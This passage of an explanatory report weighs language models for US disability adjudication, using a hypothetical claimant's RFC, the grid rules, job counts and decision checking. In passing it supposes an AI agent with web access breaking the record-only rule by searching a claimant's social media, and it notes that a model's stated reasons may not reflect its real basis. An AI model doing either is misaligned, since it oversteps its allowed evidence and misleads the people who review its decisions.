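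The model would then have to weigh the fourteen visits against the poor explanation. SSA's rule gives no numerical weights for this. Training would, in effect, set them, and the model would apply them to every claimant in the country, although no official had chosen them or could say what they were. SSA would normally have to go through rulemaking to make treating doctors count for more or less. The judge's weighting is no more precise, but the judge has to justify it on the facts of the individual case.

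The judge may also reject both doctors' figures and find, say, that Dunn can sit for five hours. Averaging the doctors' figures doesn't justify that finding, though, and a model that tends to average conflicting numbers could produce five hours without any evidence for it. Her lawyer could catch this by asking which page of the record supports the figure.

### What Dunn says about sitting

Dunn testifies that she has to lie down after sitting for thirty minutes. No scan can confirm or refute this, so SSA has a two-part procedure for evaluating pain and other symptoms.

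The first part is whether Dunn has a medical condition that could reasonably be expected to cause such pain. This requirement is easy to meet and does not depend on how bad she says the pain is. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 16-3p* (2016) gives the example of a person who reports extreme pain and passes even though a knee X-ray shows only mild changes. Dunn has a disc pressing on a nerve, so she passes easily, and software could have assembled the evidence for this part.

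The second part is how intense and persistent the pain is, and how far it limits her work. The judge looks at her daily activities, her medicines and their side effects, what triggers the pain, and what she does to relieve it, such as lying down. Under the Social Security Administration's *How we evaluate symptoms, including pain*, the judge may not reject her account solely because the medical tests do not support it. The judge accepts the limits she describes to the extent that they "can reasonably be accepted as consistent" with the rest of the evidence.

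SSA stopped using the word "credibility" for this in 2016, to make clear that judges should not be assessing a claimant's character. They compare her statements with one another and with the file. That sounds like a job for software, and some of it is. A language model might report within a minute that:

- on her application form, two years ago, Dunn wrote that she could sit for an hour;
- Dr Orr recorded that she sat for 25 minutes without visible discomfort;
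- she told her counsellor about the two-hour journey to the funeral.

These finds are useful, but none shows that her testimony is wrong. Her back may have got worse since she filled in the form, and SSA acknowledges in its ruling that symptoms can vary or worsen. The twenty-five minutes doesn't contradict her testimony, because it is less than thirty. The judge can ask how she travelled to the funeral, and if she answers that her brother drove while she lay across the back seat, the note about the trip would support her testimony.

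The best use of a model in the RFC assessment may be to give the judge, before the hearing, a list of apparent conflicts to ask about. If the judge sees the list only afterwards, with the draft decision, Dunn has lost her chance to explain. The list also has to include conflicts that help her, because a program that checked only her statements for contradictions, and not Dr Orr's, would make her look less reliable than him.

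Someone then has to decide whether to accept the claimant's explanation. The judge has watched her give it, usually by video, and may consider what was visible, but may not accept or reject her complaints on that basis alone. A model that read the transcript would have the same words and might weigh them sensibly. It might also be less swayed by the claimant's charm. But if it got the answer wrong, nobody could trust its account of what had persuaded it.

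SSA also requires the judge to rely only on evidence in the record and, with limited exceptions, bars adjudicators from looking for non-medical evidence on their own. An AI agent with web access could break this rule by looking up Dunn's social media. A less obvious problem is that even a model without web access has learned a great deal about people with back pain from its training. If some of that affected the estimate, Dunn could not find it in the list of exhibits and respond to it.

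The word "reasonably" in the regulation poses a separate problem. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel, 2026) compares chatbots with people on what counts as reasonable in legal disputes. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) sums up the result as "close, but not perfect", with good performance in some areas and worrying trends in others. That is encouraging for ordinary disputes, where the legal question is what most people would think. It is less relevant to Dunn, because most people's opinion about sitting with a bad back is not evidence of how long she can sit.

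### Seven months without a doctor

Dunn's file contains no medical visits for seven months in the year after she stopped work, because she had lost her employer's health insurance. A judge could mistake this gap for a sign that the pain was bearable.

SSA allows the judge to hold a lack of treatment against a claimant only after considering possible reasons for it. Its 2016 ruling lists several, including intolerable side effects, an inability to afford treatment without access to free or low-cost care, and a mental impairment that stops a person from recognising the need for help. The judge may need to ask the claimant about these reasons. SSA's staff instructions, *Consider the consistency of the statements regarding the symptoms throughout the case*, also require the adjudicator to explain how the reasons affected the evaluation.

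Courts sometimes send a case back so that SSA can reconsider whether the claimant could afford treatment. In *Perryman v. Kijakazi* (2022), a federal magistrate judge in North Carolina recommended vacating SSA's denial and sending the case back, in particular so that SSA could reconsider the claimant's statement that he could not.

A language model could find the gap in Dunn's visits by listing them month by month. It might also find the cause in a receptionist's note that she cancelled an appointment because her "coverage ended". A tired human reader would probably skip that note. The model could then check the hearing transcript and warn the judge that nobody had asked her about the gap.

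Suppose, though, that there was a free clinic forty minutes away and Dunn did not go. She says she didn't know about it and was barely leaving the house in those months. The judge has to decide whether that is a good enough reason, which depends on her depression, her transport and whether the judge believes her. SSA could not settle this with a rule about distance to the nearest clinic.

The gap also hurts Dunn's claim by leaving no evidence of what she could do in those months, which may have been her worst. Her situation is common. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), from a task force on AI in disability benefits, describes claimants who bring very little medical evidence because they lack insurance, have been homeless or live far from medical care. A model that learned from past decisions that claimants with short files tend to lose would in effect treat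 poverty as a reason to find people fit to work. SSA could check for this by comparing the RFCs of insured and uninsured claimants with similar examination results, before and after it introduced a tool.

### What software can find

About 80 percent of the material in medical records is unstructured, according to the same task force. It cites one study's estimate that half of the evidence repeated material from earlier visits, and one large medical centre's estimate that outpatient records grew by 60 percent between 2009 and 2018. Only a tiny part of this material matters for the RFC. IMAGEN can help examiners find diagnoses and lab results, but clinic records have no field for observations such as "had to lie down after an hour".

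Researchers at the National Institutes of Health have worked with SSA on this narrower problem. In one line of work, experts marked every description of mobility in a set of physical therapists' notes, and the researchers trained software to find similar descriptions. These notes are probably the easiest place to find them, because physical therapists routinely write about movement. Software that does well on them might still miss a remark about lying down in a family doctor's note about a sinus infection. It might also miss remarks about concentration or getting on with colleagues, which people describe in far more varied ways.

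Newer language models need much less of this special training, and they can recognise that "spent most of the visit on the exam table" may bear on sitting. When they summarise, however, they can leave out details the judge needs. "Chronic back pain, worse with activity" is a fair summary of Dunn's chart for a doctor treating her, but it is nearly useless for an RFC, which needs the hour, the thirty minutes and the afternoons. A test of a summarising tool for this work should therefore count how many durations, weights and frequencies the summary keeps, and check whether each still has the right date and speaker. Those details affect how a judge should read "Patient can sit for an hour", which could be Dr Hale's measurement or something Dunn wrote on a form two years ago.

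The best field evidence on judges who use a language model comes from Pakistan. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a randomised trial with 1,559 judges in 118 courts. One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and six 90-minute lectures on which tasks suited it and how to check its output. A second group got JudgeGPT and a general seminar on technology and law, and a control group got only the seminar.

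Access to the tool did little by itself. Judges with the targeted training used it four times as much as those who had only the seminar. Districts with a moderate share of trained judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent, and their appeal rate fell slightly. In paired comparisons, another language model rated the trained judges' rulings better 59 percent of the time, against 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers validated its method.

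This is good evidence for training judges but weaker evidence about disability files. JudgeGPT searched statutes and past rulings, and about 60 percent of the queries were about laws, procedures or legal concepts. Nobody asked it to find a missing hour in 1,000 pages of medical notes. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so today's models would probably do better at the same tasks. The trained judges moved towards editing and summarising, asked fewer broad legal questions, and kept the decisions for themselves.

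### Notes that software wrote

Ambient scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note, further complicate the RFC. At the National Academies workshop on AI and medical records, an administrator from Iowa's state agency spoke about adjudicators' experiences with such notes. Speakers at a session on "functional proof" included Amanda Brewer, who runs physical therapy clinics in Louisiana and works on how AI-written notes affect later decisions, including disability evaluations.

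An ambient scribe could help claimants by recording the everyday remarks that the RFC depends on. If Dunn mentions that she did the washing-up sitting on a stool, the scribe may include it in the notes, whereas a hurried doctor might type only three lines about medication.

But such notes also weaken some of the signs that judges rely on:

- **Explanation.** SSA finds an opinion more persuasive when the doctor supports it with objective evidence and explains it. If a program turns Dr Hale's ticked boxes into two fluent pages, the opinion looks much better supported, though he has not thought about it any harder.
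- **Agreement.** Two clinics that record "ambulates independently, no acute distress" seem to confirm each other. If both use the same software with the same default phrases, they may not.
- **Dunn's own words.** SSA compares what she said at different times. If she told her doctor that she could sit for half an hour "on a good day" and the scribe dropped those words, her later testimony will seem inconsistent with a statement she never made.

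Labelling every note that AI helped write would help SSA a little, but the label will hardly distinguish between notes if most soon carry one. Giving all such notes less weight would penalise patients for their clinic's choice of software. SSA would benefit more from knowing whether the doctor corrected the draft and whether a recording still exists. When one phrase in a note could decide the claim, the judge can also ask Dunn what she said, or write to Dr Hale.

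The workshop's scope also included the use of AI to commit and detect fraud. A judge's experience may become a less reliable way to spot invented records, because they used to be clumsily worded and a model can now write one that looks ordinary. Checking that the visit appears in the clinic's own system is a better safeguard than judging the prose, and software can do that check.

### Models and judges on the same case

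Several researchers have given language models the same cases as human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) reused an experiment that others had run on 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent, which made four versions of the case, with about eight judges for each.

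OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked.

Their next paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more everyday dispute about which state's law should apply to a car accident. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the paper, the experiment varied the place of the accident, which side seemed more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The 61 federal judges who had earlier decided the same dispute did so in 52 percent of cases. With 61 judges, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but it would still be far below 100 percent.

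Among other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50, according to *AI jako soudce*, a report in the Czech magazine Computertrends. Sympathy made no difference to the judges this time, so the effect in the war crimes case may not occur in other cases. All of these models are now old, and two of them had already scored 100 percent.

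These results are strong evidence that software can apply law to facts. In Dunn's case, ignoring sympathy would even be an advantage, because SSA does not want its judges to decide whether she is a nice or truthful person. But both experiments supplied undisputed facts, such as where the car crashed. In Dunn's case, the law is fairly simple and the dispute is about the facts, in particular whether she can sit for four hours or six.

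Posner and Saran are cautious for a related reason. They argue that judges have some freedom where the law sets a standard instead of a strict rule, so what looks like inconsistency may be a deliberate effort to avoid a bad result. This argument applies less to SSA's judges, who are not allowed to depart from the RFC rules just because the outcome seems harsh. It also does not explain all the mistakes in the experiments. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, mentions factual and legal errors by the human judges in the accident case.

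Posner also objected in the lecture that a model gives plausible reasons for its decisions, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations". Judges rationalise too, but the objection applies directly to the RFC because SSA's rulings require adjudicators to explain how they resolved each important conflict in the evidence, and that explanation is most of what Dunn can attack on appeal. If it doesn't describe the actual basis for the finding, she may refute all of it without addressing the mistake.

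An experiment closer to SSA's needs would give models real disability files with unresolved conflicts, and it should also test what changes the models' conclusions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used 20 model configurations as judges and had other models of differing ability argue cases before them. That design would suit SSA because nobody argues against the claimant at its hearings and nearly a quarter of claimants have no representative. If a skillfully argued brief could change a model's RFC by two hours, Dunn's result would depend even more than it does now on whether she had found a good lawyer.

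The order of the evidence needs the same treatment. Wills, who tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 for order bias in simplified criminal cases, cites earlier research which found that order influences even professional judges. SSA could run a model on Dunn's file fifty times, shuffling the exhibits each time. If the answer kept changing between four hours and six, the model would be no steadier than the judges it was meant to replace. Software has a real advantage in that it can be tested this way, since a judge can't read the same file fifty times as if it were new.

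### Whether inconsistent judges are a reason to replace them

Much of the disparity between SSA's judges probably comes from the RFC, because one judge would believe Dunn about the thirty minutes and another would not. A finding that depends on which judge gets the case may seem hardly worth protecting.

The complaint about judges is fair, but a more consistent program could still make more mistakes. Take 100 claimants with evidence like Dunn's, and suppose that 60 could sit for six hours and 40 could not. Judges who each got 70 percent of both groups right would wrongly find 12 people able to sit for six hours and 18 unable to, for 30 mistakes in all. A program that always answered "six hours" would be perfectly consistent and would make 40 mistakes, all against the claimant.

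There is a better argument for the program. If judges' mistakes are partly random, combining several judges should cancel some of them out. Three judges who are each right 70 percent of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, would be right by majority vote in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

or 78 percent of cases. A model trained on thousands of decisions learns something like this combined view, so it could in principle do better than the typical judge it learned from. That is a serious point, and I doubt that "judges are human" is an adequate reply to it.

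However, combining judges' views only corrects mistakes that the judges do not share. If most of them read a gap in treatment as a sign of mild pain, the combined view contains that mistake in full, and there is no longer a sceptical judge to decide the next case differently. SSA could not easily find out whether the judges shared a mistake, because it has no record of how long the claimants could actually sit.

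Differences between models are another source of inconsistency. In the accident case, scores ranged from 50 to 100 percent depending on the model. If SSA replaced its model in June, two people with the same evidence could get different RFCs in May and July without knowing why.

*The Judge Variable* (2025) suggests a way to use models without replacing anyone. It trained some models on the past decisions of individual judges, and one on similar cases from many judges, to compare what the models decided in the same case. SSA could do the same to find out where its judges disagree, without using any model's answer in Dunn's case. If the models agreed about lifting but disagreed about gaps in treatment, SSA would know that it needed a clearer rule on those gaps or better training for judges.

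Some disagreement would remain even then, because some files support two answers. Posner says of such close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." If the judge relies on Dr Orr's measurements because they were thorough, and finds that Dunn can sit for six hours, her lawyer can reply, for example, that Dr Orr saw her before her foot weakened, and the Appeals Council can check the dates.

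## Deciding which jobs the claimant could do

Once the judge has decided how much Carol Dunn can sit, stand and lift, he or she must decide whether Dunn could go back to her warehouse job and, if not, whether she could do some other job. Among SSDI claims filed in 2022, state agencies based 47 percent of their approvals and about 43 percent of their denials on the work a person could do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025). SSA automated part of this decision in 1978, without computers, by publishing tables that turn a few facts about a claimant into an answer.

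### The old job

At step four, SSA compares the claimant's RFC with the demands of her past jobs. A job counts only if she did it within the last five years, earned enough from it, stayed long enough to learn it and did not leave within 30 days. If she could still do the job, either the way she did it or the way employers generally organise it, SSA denies the claim. Her age and the number of such jobs left in the country make no difference at this step.

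Dunn passes easily because her job involved moving boxes of up to 50 pounds, which is medium work, and neither doctor thinks she can lift more than 20. Software could reliably compare the job's demands with her limits if it identified the job correctly. But a program that read "warehouse, stock records" on her form and matched it to a desk clerk's job could deny her claim because of work she never did. She would recognise the error at once if the decision named the job.

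A model trained on older decisions could also get the five-year limit wrong. Until June 2024 SSA counted jobs from the previous 15 years, so the model might find that a claimant could return to a receptionist's job she left nine years ago.

### A table with four inputs

At step five SSA has to show that the claimant could do other work. Its tables, the grid rules, work as a function of four inputs:

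decision = f(strength level, age group, education, work experience)

The Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404* has one table each for people who can do at most sedentary, light or medium work. Each numbered row covers one combination of age, education and work experience, and gives the result as "disabled" or "not disabled". The main age groups are under 50, 50 to 54, and 55 and over. Education ranges from illiterate to high school or more. For work experience, the judge decides whether the claimant's past work was skilled and, if so, whether those skills would carry over to other jobs.

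Suppose Dunn finished high school in 1990, and that her warehouse job was semi-skilled but taught her nothing she could use in lighter work.

| Dunn's age | Most she can do | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Light work | 202.14 | Not disabled |
| 54 | Sedentary work | 201.14 | Disabled |
| 55 | Light work | 202.06 | Disabled |

If the judge classed the warehouse job as unskilled, the rule numbers would change but the results would not.

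A program could find the right row every time, but the findings that lead to the row are much less certain. Dr Orr's opinion implies that Dunn can do light work, and Dr Hale's implies that she can do sedentary work at most. The other three inputs are the same either way, so whether she gets benefits depends on which doctor the judge believes. Work experience can matter just as much. If the judge found that keeping stock records had given Dunn skills for a desk job, rule 201.15 would make her "not disabled" even if she could do only sedentary work.

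The table also requires a judge who thinks it 55 percent likely that Dunn can do light work to use the same row as a judge who is certain. If judges applied that row to 100 claimants with the same 55 percent likelihood, they would deny all of them, and about 45 of the denials would be wrong.

Software could help by rerunning the table with each input moved one step. For Dunn, it would show that the result changes if her strength level drops or she turns 55, so the judge would know which finding needed the most care. A judge could misuse the report to work backwards from a preferred outcome, though experienced judges presumably know these rows already.

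### Why the Supreme Court allowed the tables

Before 1978, vocational experts testified case by case about the jobs a claimant could do, and critics complained that similar claimants got different answers. SSA then replaced much of this testimony with tables. Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back, challenged them. She was 52, with a limited education and a history of unskilled work. An ALJ found that she could do light work, which meant she was "not disabled" under the tables. A federal appeals court ruled that SSA had to identify specific jobs so that she could respond.

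In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. SSA had to decide what Campbell herself could do on evidence from a hearing. But the types and numbers of jobs in the national economy are an issue "not unique to each claimant", so SSA could settle it once by regulation rather than at every hearing. Campbell could not complain that she had no chance to contest the job figures at her hearing, because they had already been tested in the rulemaking.

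This reasoning supports applying published rules, whether a clerk or a computer applies them. It gives much less support to using a model to estimate how many jobs each claimant could do, because nobody outside SSA would have had a chance to test the estimate in advance.

Justice Brennan agreed about the tables but criticised the hearing. One doctor had written, without explanation, that Campbell could return to "light-duty work". Another had written that she could lift only up to 10 pounds, which would have put her in the sedentary table and won her the claim. Campbell said she could not lift things, but the judge never asked how much she could lift. He also didn't ask whether the first doctor's "light-duty work" meant the same as SSA's "light work". A program that matched phrases in the file could easily overlook that possible difference too.

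SSA later found Campbell disabled from January 1981. According to Brennan, it did so after considering severe emotional complications that the first judge had not explored.

### Limits other than strength

The tables have no column for Dunn's depression. SSA calls limits such as poor concentration, difficulty stooping or an intolerance of dust "nonexertional" because they do not concern strength. When a claimant has both strength and nonexertional limits, the judge first checks whether the strength limits alone make the claimant "disabled" under the tables, in which case the claim succeeds. Otherwise, the judge uses the table row only as a framework and has to consider how many of the remaining jobs the nonexertional limits rule out.

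This makes the tables safer for approving claims than for denying them. If the judge finds that Dunn can do only sedentary work, she is disabled under rule 201.14 and her depression no longer matters. If the judge finds that she can do light work but has trouble concentrating, the judge cannot deny the claim on rule 202.14 alone. A program could therefore apply the "disabled" rows once a person had settled the inputs, but it should pass a claim like Dunn's to a person before any denial. SSA could find errors by searching for denials based only on a grid rule even though the RFC includes a mental limit.

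The tables also don't give an answer when a claimant's strength falls between two levels. If the judge finds that Dunn can stand for five hours, she can do more than sedentary work but less than the full range of light work. The Congressional Research Service, citing SSA's policies, reports that adjudicators use the tables more often as a framework than to direct the result, so the fully mechanical part of step five is smaller than it looks from the tables.

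In the remaining cases, the adjudicator must judge how far the extra limits "erode" the range of available jobs. The tables assume about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations, or about 1,600 when light ones are included. On 28 October 2026, SSA revised its instructions for people who cannot do the full range of sedentary work, with guidelines on whether a limit erodes that range slightly or significantly (Newsroom America, *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions*, 2026). Those guidelines matter most to claimants under 50. Someone with Dunn's age, schooling and work record who can do no more than sedentary work would be found disabled without them.

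### Four months short of a birthday

The Social Security Administration's *§ 404.1563. Your age as a vocational factor* bars judges from applying the age groups "mechanically" to a claimant who is close to the next older group. *DI 25015.006 Borderline Age* (2024), part of the agency's staff manual, limits this exception to claimants within six months of that group. It applies only if the claimant would lose at her real age and win in the older group.

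Suppose the judge finds that Dunn can do light work and decides her claim when she is 54 years and 8 months old. A computer can work out that she is within six months of turning 55. The judge then has to consider whether the rest of her case justifies treating her as 55. SSA describes a "sliding scale", where the further a claimant is from her birthday, the worse the other facts must be for her, but it gives no numbers. Dunn's high school diploma and recent, steady work do not help her, but her poor concentration does if it makes light work harder without ruling out a large part of it.

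The manual also forbids counting the same fact twice. In one of its examples, a man aged 54 years and 7 months could do medium work but could crouch only occasionally. The adjudicator used a light-work rule because of the crouching limit, and so could not cite that limit again as a reason to treat him as 55. A rule-based program could avoid double-counting by recording why it chose each rule. A model trained to predict outcomes from whole files would give the crouching limit whatever weight best fitted past decisions, and nobody could tell whether it had counted the limit twice.

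SSA could detect mechanical decisions by plotting approval rates against age in months. A jump at exactly 55, with no rise in the six months before, would suggest that nobody was using the exception. A jump at 54 and a half would suggest that software was granting it automatically, which the manual also forbids.

The timing of the decision also matters. *A Fifth Circuit Decision Clarifying Borderline Age* (Cronenberg, 2025) describes a man who was five months short of 55 when his disability began but 56 when the judge decided his case. In *Mitchell v. Dudek*, the court refused him the borderline-age exception because SSA measures the gap from the date of the decision or the date the claimant's insurance runs out. Cronenberg objects that a claimant can lose the exception because SSA's first decision was wrong and the appeal took too long.

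That objection is fair, and it means that software that reorders the queue could affect whether a claimant qualifies for the exception. If a program made Dunn's decision come three months earlier, when she was 54 years and 5 months old, she would be too young to qualify.

### Counting jobs

When the tables do not settle a claim, the judge often asks a vocational expert which jobs a person with Dunn's limits could do and how many of them exist. The standard reference is the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), which the Labor Department first published in 1938 and last updated in 1991. Most of its entries date from 1977. It has 12,761 titles, according to *Vocational Testimony in Disability Adjudication*, a paper on the sources these experts use. The DOT does not cover the mental demands of work, which the judge needs to know because Dunn has depression. It also does not show how many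 jobs exist in each occupation.

In 2024 SSA stopped denying claims based on 114 DOT occupations that had nearly disappeared, such as telegrapher (Government Executive, 2025). It also began requiring stronger evidence for 13 others that courts had questioned. *Two new emergency messages address reliance on some isolated and obsolete jobs*, from NOSSCR, the organisation of claimants' representatives, lists nut sorter and dance-hall host among them. A program could quickly check every draft denial against both lists.

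Job numbers are harder to establish because federal surveys sort jobs into 867 groups, so an expert who wants a figure for one DOT title has to divide up a group's total. The group that includes inspectors, testers and sorters covers 782 titles. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 24-3p* (2024), a ruling in force since January 2025, gives a simpler example. About 3.3 million people work in fast-food and counter jobs, a group that covers six titles. The expert in the example attributes 1.3 million of those jobs to one title, fast-foods worker, based on experience and familiarity with the job market. An equal split would give about 554,000. The surveys only provide totals for whole groups, so nobody can use them to check either number.

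The same ruling ended the duty to identify and resolve conflicts between an expert's testimony and the DOT, which SSA said took too much time and led to unnecessary remands. Experts must now name their sources and explain their general approach to any estimate of job numbers. SSA considers more detailed questions unnecessary in most cases and expects a claimant's representative to raise any challenge at the hearing. In *Piemonte's Perspective*, a column for those representatives, Piemonte complains that the ruling implicitly tells judges to allow only superficial questioning. This is slightly overstated, since the judge must still ask for an explanation if the expert gives none. But a claimant without a lawyer is unlikely to realise that the 1.3 million was partly a guess.

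SSA has spent more than $300 million on a new Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that provides better data. It has figures on the mental as well as physical demands of about 500 groups of occupations. Software could compare Dunn's RFC with all 500 in seconds, whereas an expert usually names a few jobs. Comparing an RFC with job demands suits software much better than assessing the RFC, because the facts about jobs are the same for every claimant and outsiders can check them.

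Even so, a program could make its answers look more exact than they are. Suppose 30 percent of a group of 100,000 jobs let the worker choose when to sit, and 40 percent involve no contact with customers. If the two features are unrelated, 12,000 jobs have both. But the survey percentages alone are consistent with any number from zero to 30,000, and a judge who saw only "12,000" would not know that. The judge would also have to decide whether 12,000 is a "significant" number, because SSA has never set a minimum.

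### Numbers that the claimant cannot check

Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, had a damaged spine, hepatitis C and depression. At his hearing, a vocational expert testified that the country had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that he could do. When his lawyer asked for her sources, she cited the Bureau of Labor Statistics and her own surveys. She would not hand over the surveys because they were in confidential client files. The lawyer suggested removing the clients' names, but the judge still would not require her to produce the surveys. The judge awarded Biestek benefits from the month he turned 50, when his age began to count in his favour, but relied on the expert's figures to deny his claim for the years before.

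In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld the result by six votes to three. Substantial evidence means only "more than a mere scintilla", and the majority reasoned that a well-qualified expert who explains her methods can meet that standard without producing her data. It said courts should therefore look at each case separately, though producing the data would be best practice. Biestek had asked only for a blanket rule against testimony from experts who withhold their data, so the majority did not decide whether the evidence in his own case was good enough.

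The dissenters thought it plainly was not. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that the Bureau's figures are not specific enough to have produced the expert's numbers, so those numbers depended on surveys that nobody else had seen. SSA had started hiring vocational experts after a 1960 ruling that it could not deny a claim on a hearing examiner's speculation. Gorsuch saw little point in that change if SSA could now rely on a contractor's hunch.

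After *Biestek*, a finding can rest on data that the claimant cannot inspect, but there must be some other reason to trust the data. The majority imagined an expert who answers every question thoroughly and keeps her surveys private to protect her clients. A commercial program that estimates job numbers by a secret method cannot answer questions in that way, and its secrecy does not protect clients. Private companies may already produce estimates by proprietary methods, according to the Congressional Research Service. An expert who relied on such a program could describe its general approach, which might satisfy SSA's ruling, but still be unable to explain why it estimated 120,000 jobs rather than 20,000.

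There is also no good reason for secrecy, because the number of sorters in the United States is not private information about anyone. SSA could require experts to use only programs whose data and formulas a claimant's lawyer can examine. The lawyer could then argue about whether a formula was right, which would be far more useful than the argument in Biestek's hearing.

### Plans to change the rules

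In 2025 SSA was preparing a regulation that would have replaced the old job data and changed the role of age. Four SSA officials told ProPublica that it would have almost entirely removed age as a factor. The Washington Post reported that officials were considering either doing that or raising the age threshold to 60, according to MS NOW's *Despite campaign promises, White House eyes new changes to Social Security*.

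With either change, Dunn would probably have lost her claim. Under rule 201.28, a 30-year-old with her schooling and work record who can do only sedentary work is "not disabled". If SSA treated her like that 30-year-old, she would lose even if the judge accepted everything Dr Hale wrote about her back.

An Urban Institute analysis estimated that cutting the number of eligible claimants by 10 percent would reduce benefits by $82 billion over ten years, AARP reported. The 10 percent is an assumption rather than a prediction of the rule's effect, because SSA never published the details. SSA had dropped the plan by November 2025, according to Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). The rule is also not on SSA's 3 July 2026 list of planned rules, according to Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).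 It could still return, because officials considered a similar draft during the first Trump administration, according to AARP's *SSA drops disability insurance changes*.

Abandoning the regulation also held up the new job data, because SSA maintains that it must rewrite its rules before it can fully adopt the survey. It had spent $8.9 million on a web tool for adjudicators to look up the results, but paused that work in 2021 to develop new policies. The Congressional Research Service expects that if SSA used the new data, some people would lose benefits because they could do modern jobs that the DOT omits, while others would gain them because the only jobs they could perform have disappeared.

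SSA could update the job data without changing the age groups, and that would probably meet less resistance. For now, the DOT remains its main source. The IMAGEN project, which the Technology Modernization Fund is financing, may give adjudicators job information sooner, but a faster search of the DOT would still return descriptions written in 1991 or earlier.

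## Drafting and checking the written decision

Suppose the judge sides with Dr Orr, finds that Carol Dunn can do light work despite some trouble concentrating, and denies her claim. If Dunn appeals, the written decision will be the main evidence of how the judge reached that result. Someone other than the judge will probably write it.

### From the judge's instructions to a signature

According to Glaze and colleagues, hearing offices have for decades produced decisions on an assembly line, with the judge and the decision writer each working alone.

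The Social Security Administration's *Decision Writing Instructions* (2026), last revised on 8 October, makes the judge "solely responsible" for analysing the evidence and making every finding. The judge cannot delegate that to the writer. Because the writer may work in another office, the instructions also have to make sense without a conversation. For Dunn they would have to cover:

- which impairments are severe, which listings the judge considered, and the evidence for the step-three finding;
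- the RFC, one ability at a time, with the evidence for each limit;
- how well supported and how consistent each doctor's opinion is;
- how far her account of her pain fits the rest of the file;
- the jobs the vocational expert named, and how many of each exist.

The RFC must match one that the judge described to the vocational expert at the hearing, or the judge must explain the difference. The expert's job numbers apply only to the person the judge described. The judge also may not tell the writer to listen to the recording and pick out the jobs.

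The writer then opens a template that sets out the five steps in order and adds the findings and reasons. The Social Security Administration's *Writing the Decision* (2017) requires the reasons to reconcile any significant inconsistencies in the evidence and bars stock phrases that the agency has not prescribed. The draft goes back to the judge, who must proofread the dates, citations and other details before signing.

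If everyone follows these rules, the judge has weighed all the evidence before the writer starts drafting. If the judge's instructions say only "Orr persuasive, Hale not", the writer should ask the judge why, but a writer with a quota to meet might look through the file for a reason instead.

### The Appeals Council's decision tree

SSA first used software in this process at the Appeals Council, which reviews decisions that judges have already issued. The Council's analysts used to write free-form notes on a wide variety of forms, describing possible errors and recommending what to do. Two analysts could read the same decision and write about different issues, and their findings were hard to count.

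The Appeals Council Analysis Tool (ACAT) replaced the notes with an electronic questionnaire built on the council's tree of about 2,000 types of decision. An analyst who records that the judge denied Dunn at step five would then answer questions about that step, not about her earnings. The council also defined a good decision more narrowly, as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. Hearing offices had used the vaguer phrase "legally sufficient".

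ACAT's main benefit was probably the data it collected. Once analysts recorded errors in fixed categories, SSA could count them by hearing office and by court. Staff made colour-coded tables showing how often each federal district court cited each reason for remand. Executives took the figures to judicial conferences, where most of the federal judges had never seen detailed data about their own rulings. SSA also used the data to train its judges and to rewrite unclear guidance.

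The questionnaire cannot ensure that analysts notice the relevant evidence. If an analyst overlooks the note on page 612 that Dunn must lie down after an hour on her feet, ACAT will store "no error" in the field where the error should have been recorded.

### How Insight checks a draft

Insight, which originated in the same appeals office, analyzes the written decision itself. The Social Security Administration (2024) classes it as decision support and says it provides real-time alerts about potential quality issues. The software works in three stages.

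First, the software extracts the findings and reasons from the text. The template makes this much easier, because a step-two finding always follows a step-one finding under a predictable heading. Second, it fetches data about the claimant from SSA's case systems, such as date of birth and claim history. Third, it compares the two, using fixed rules for some checks and machine learning for others, and raises a flag if it detects any of roughly thirty kinds of problem. Each flag links to the relevant policy.

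One of Insight's checks is whether an age rule cited in the decision applies to the claimant. Suppose the writer drafts Dunn's denial under rule 202.14, which covers people aged 50 to 54, but Dunn turns 55 before the judge signs it. Insight would compare the rule in the draft with the birth date in the case system and flag the mismatch. At 55, with the same RFC, she qualifies as disabled under rule 202.06. A tired judge could easily miss this, and the flag might spare Dunn a year of appeals.

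Insight would not catch the more serious problem in Dunn's case, because it checks the decision against itself and against SSA's case data, but not against the medical evidence. A denial that omits page 612 would still pass.

A flag can also lead to the wrong fix. Suppose that in a draft, Dunn has moderate trouble concentrating but her RFC has no mental limits. The judge may have forgotten a limit that would have ruled out some of the jobs. But the quickest way to clear the flag is to change "moderate" to "mild", which removes the conflict without anyone reconsidering the finding. SSA could look for this by comparing drafts before and after each flag and counting how often the writer changed a finding without new instructions from the judge.

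### What the studies of Insight found

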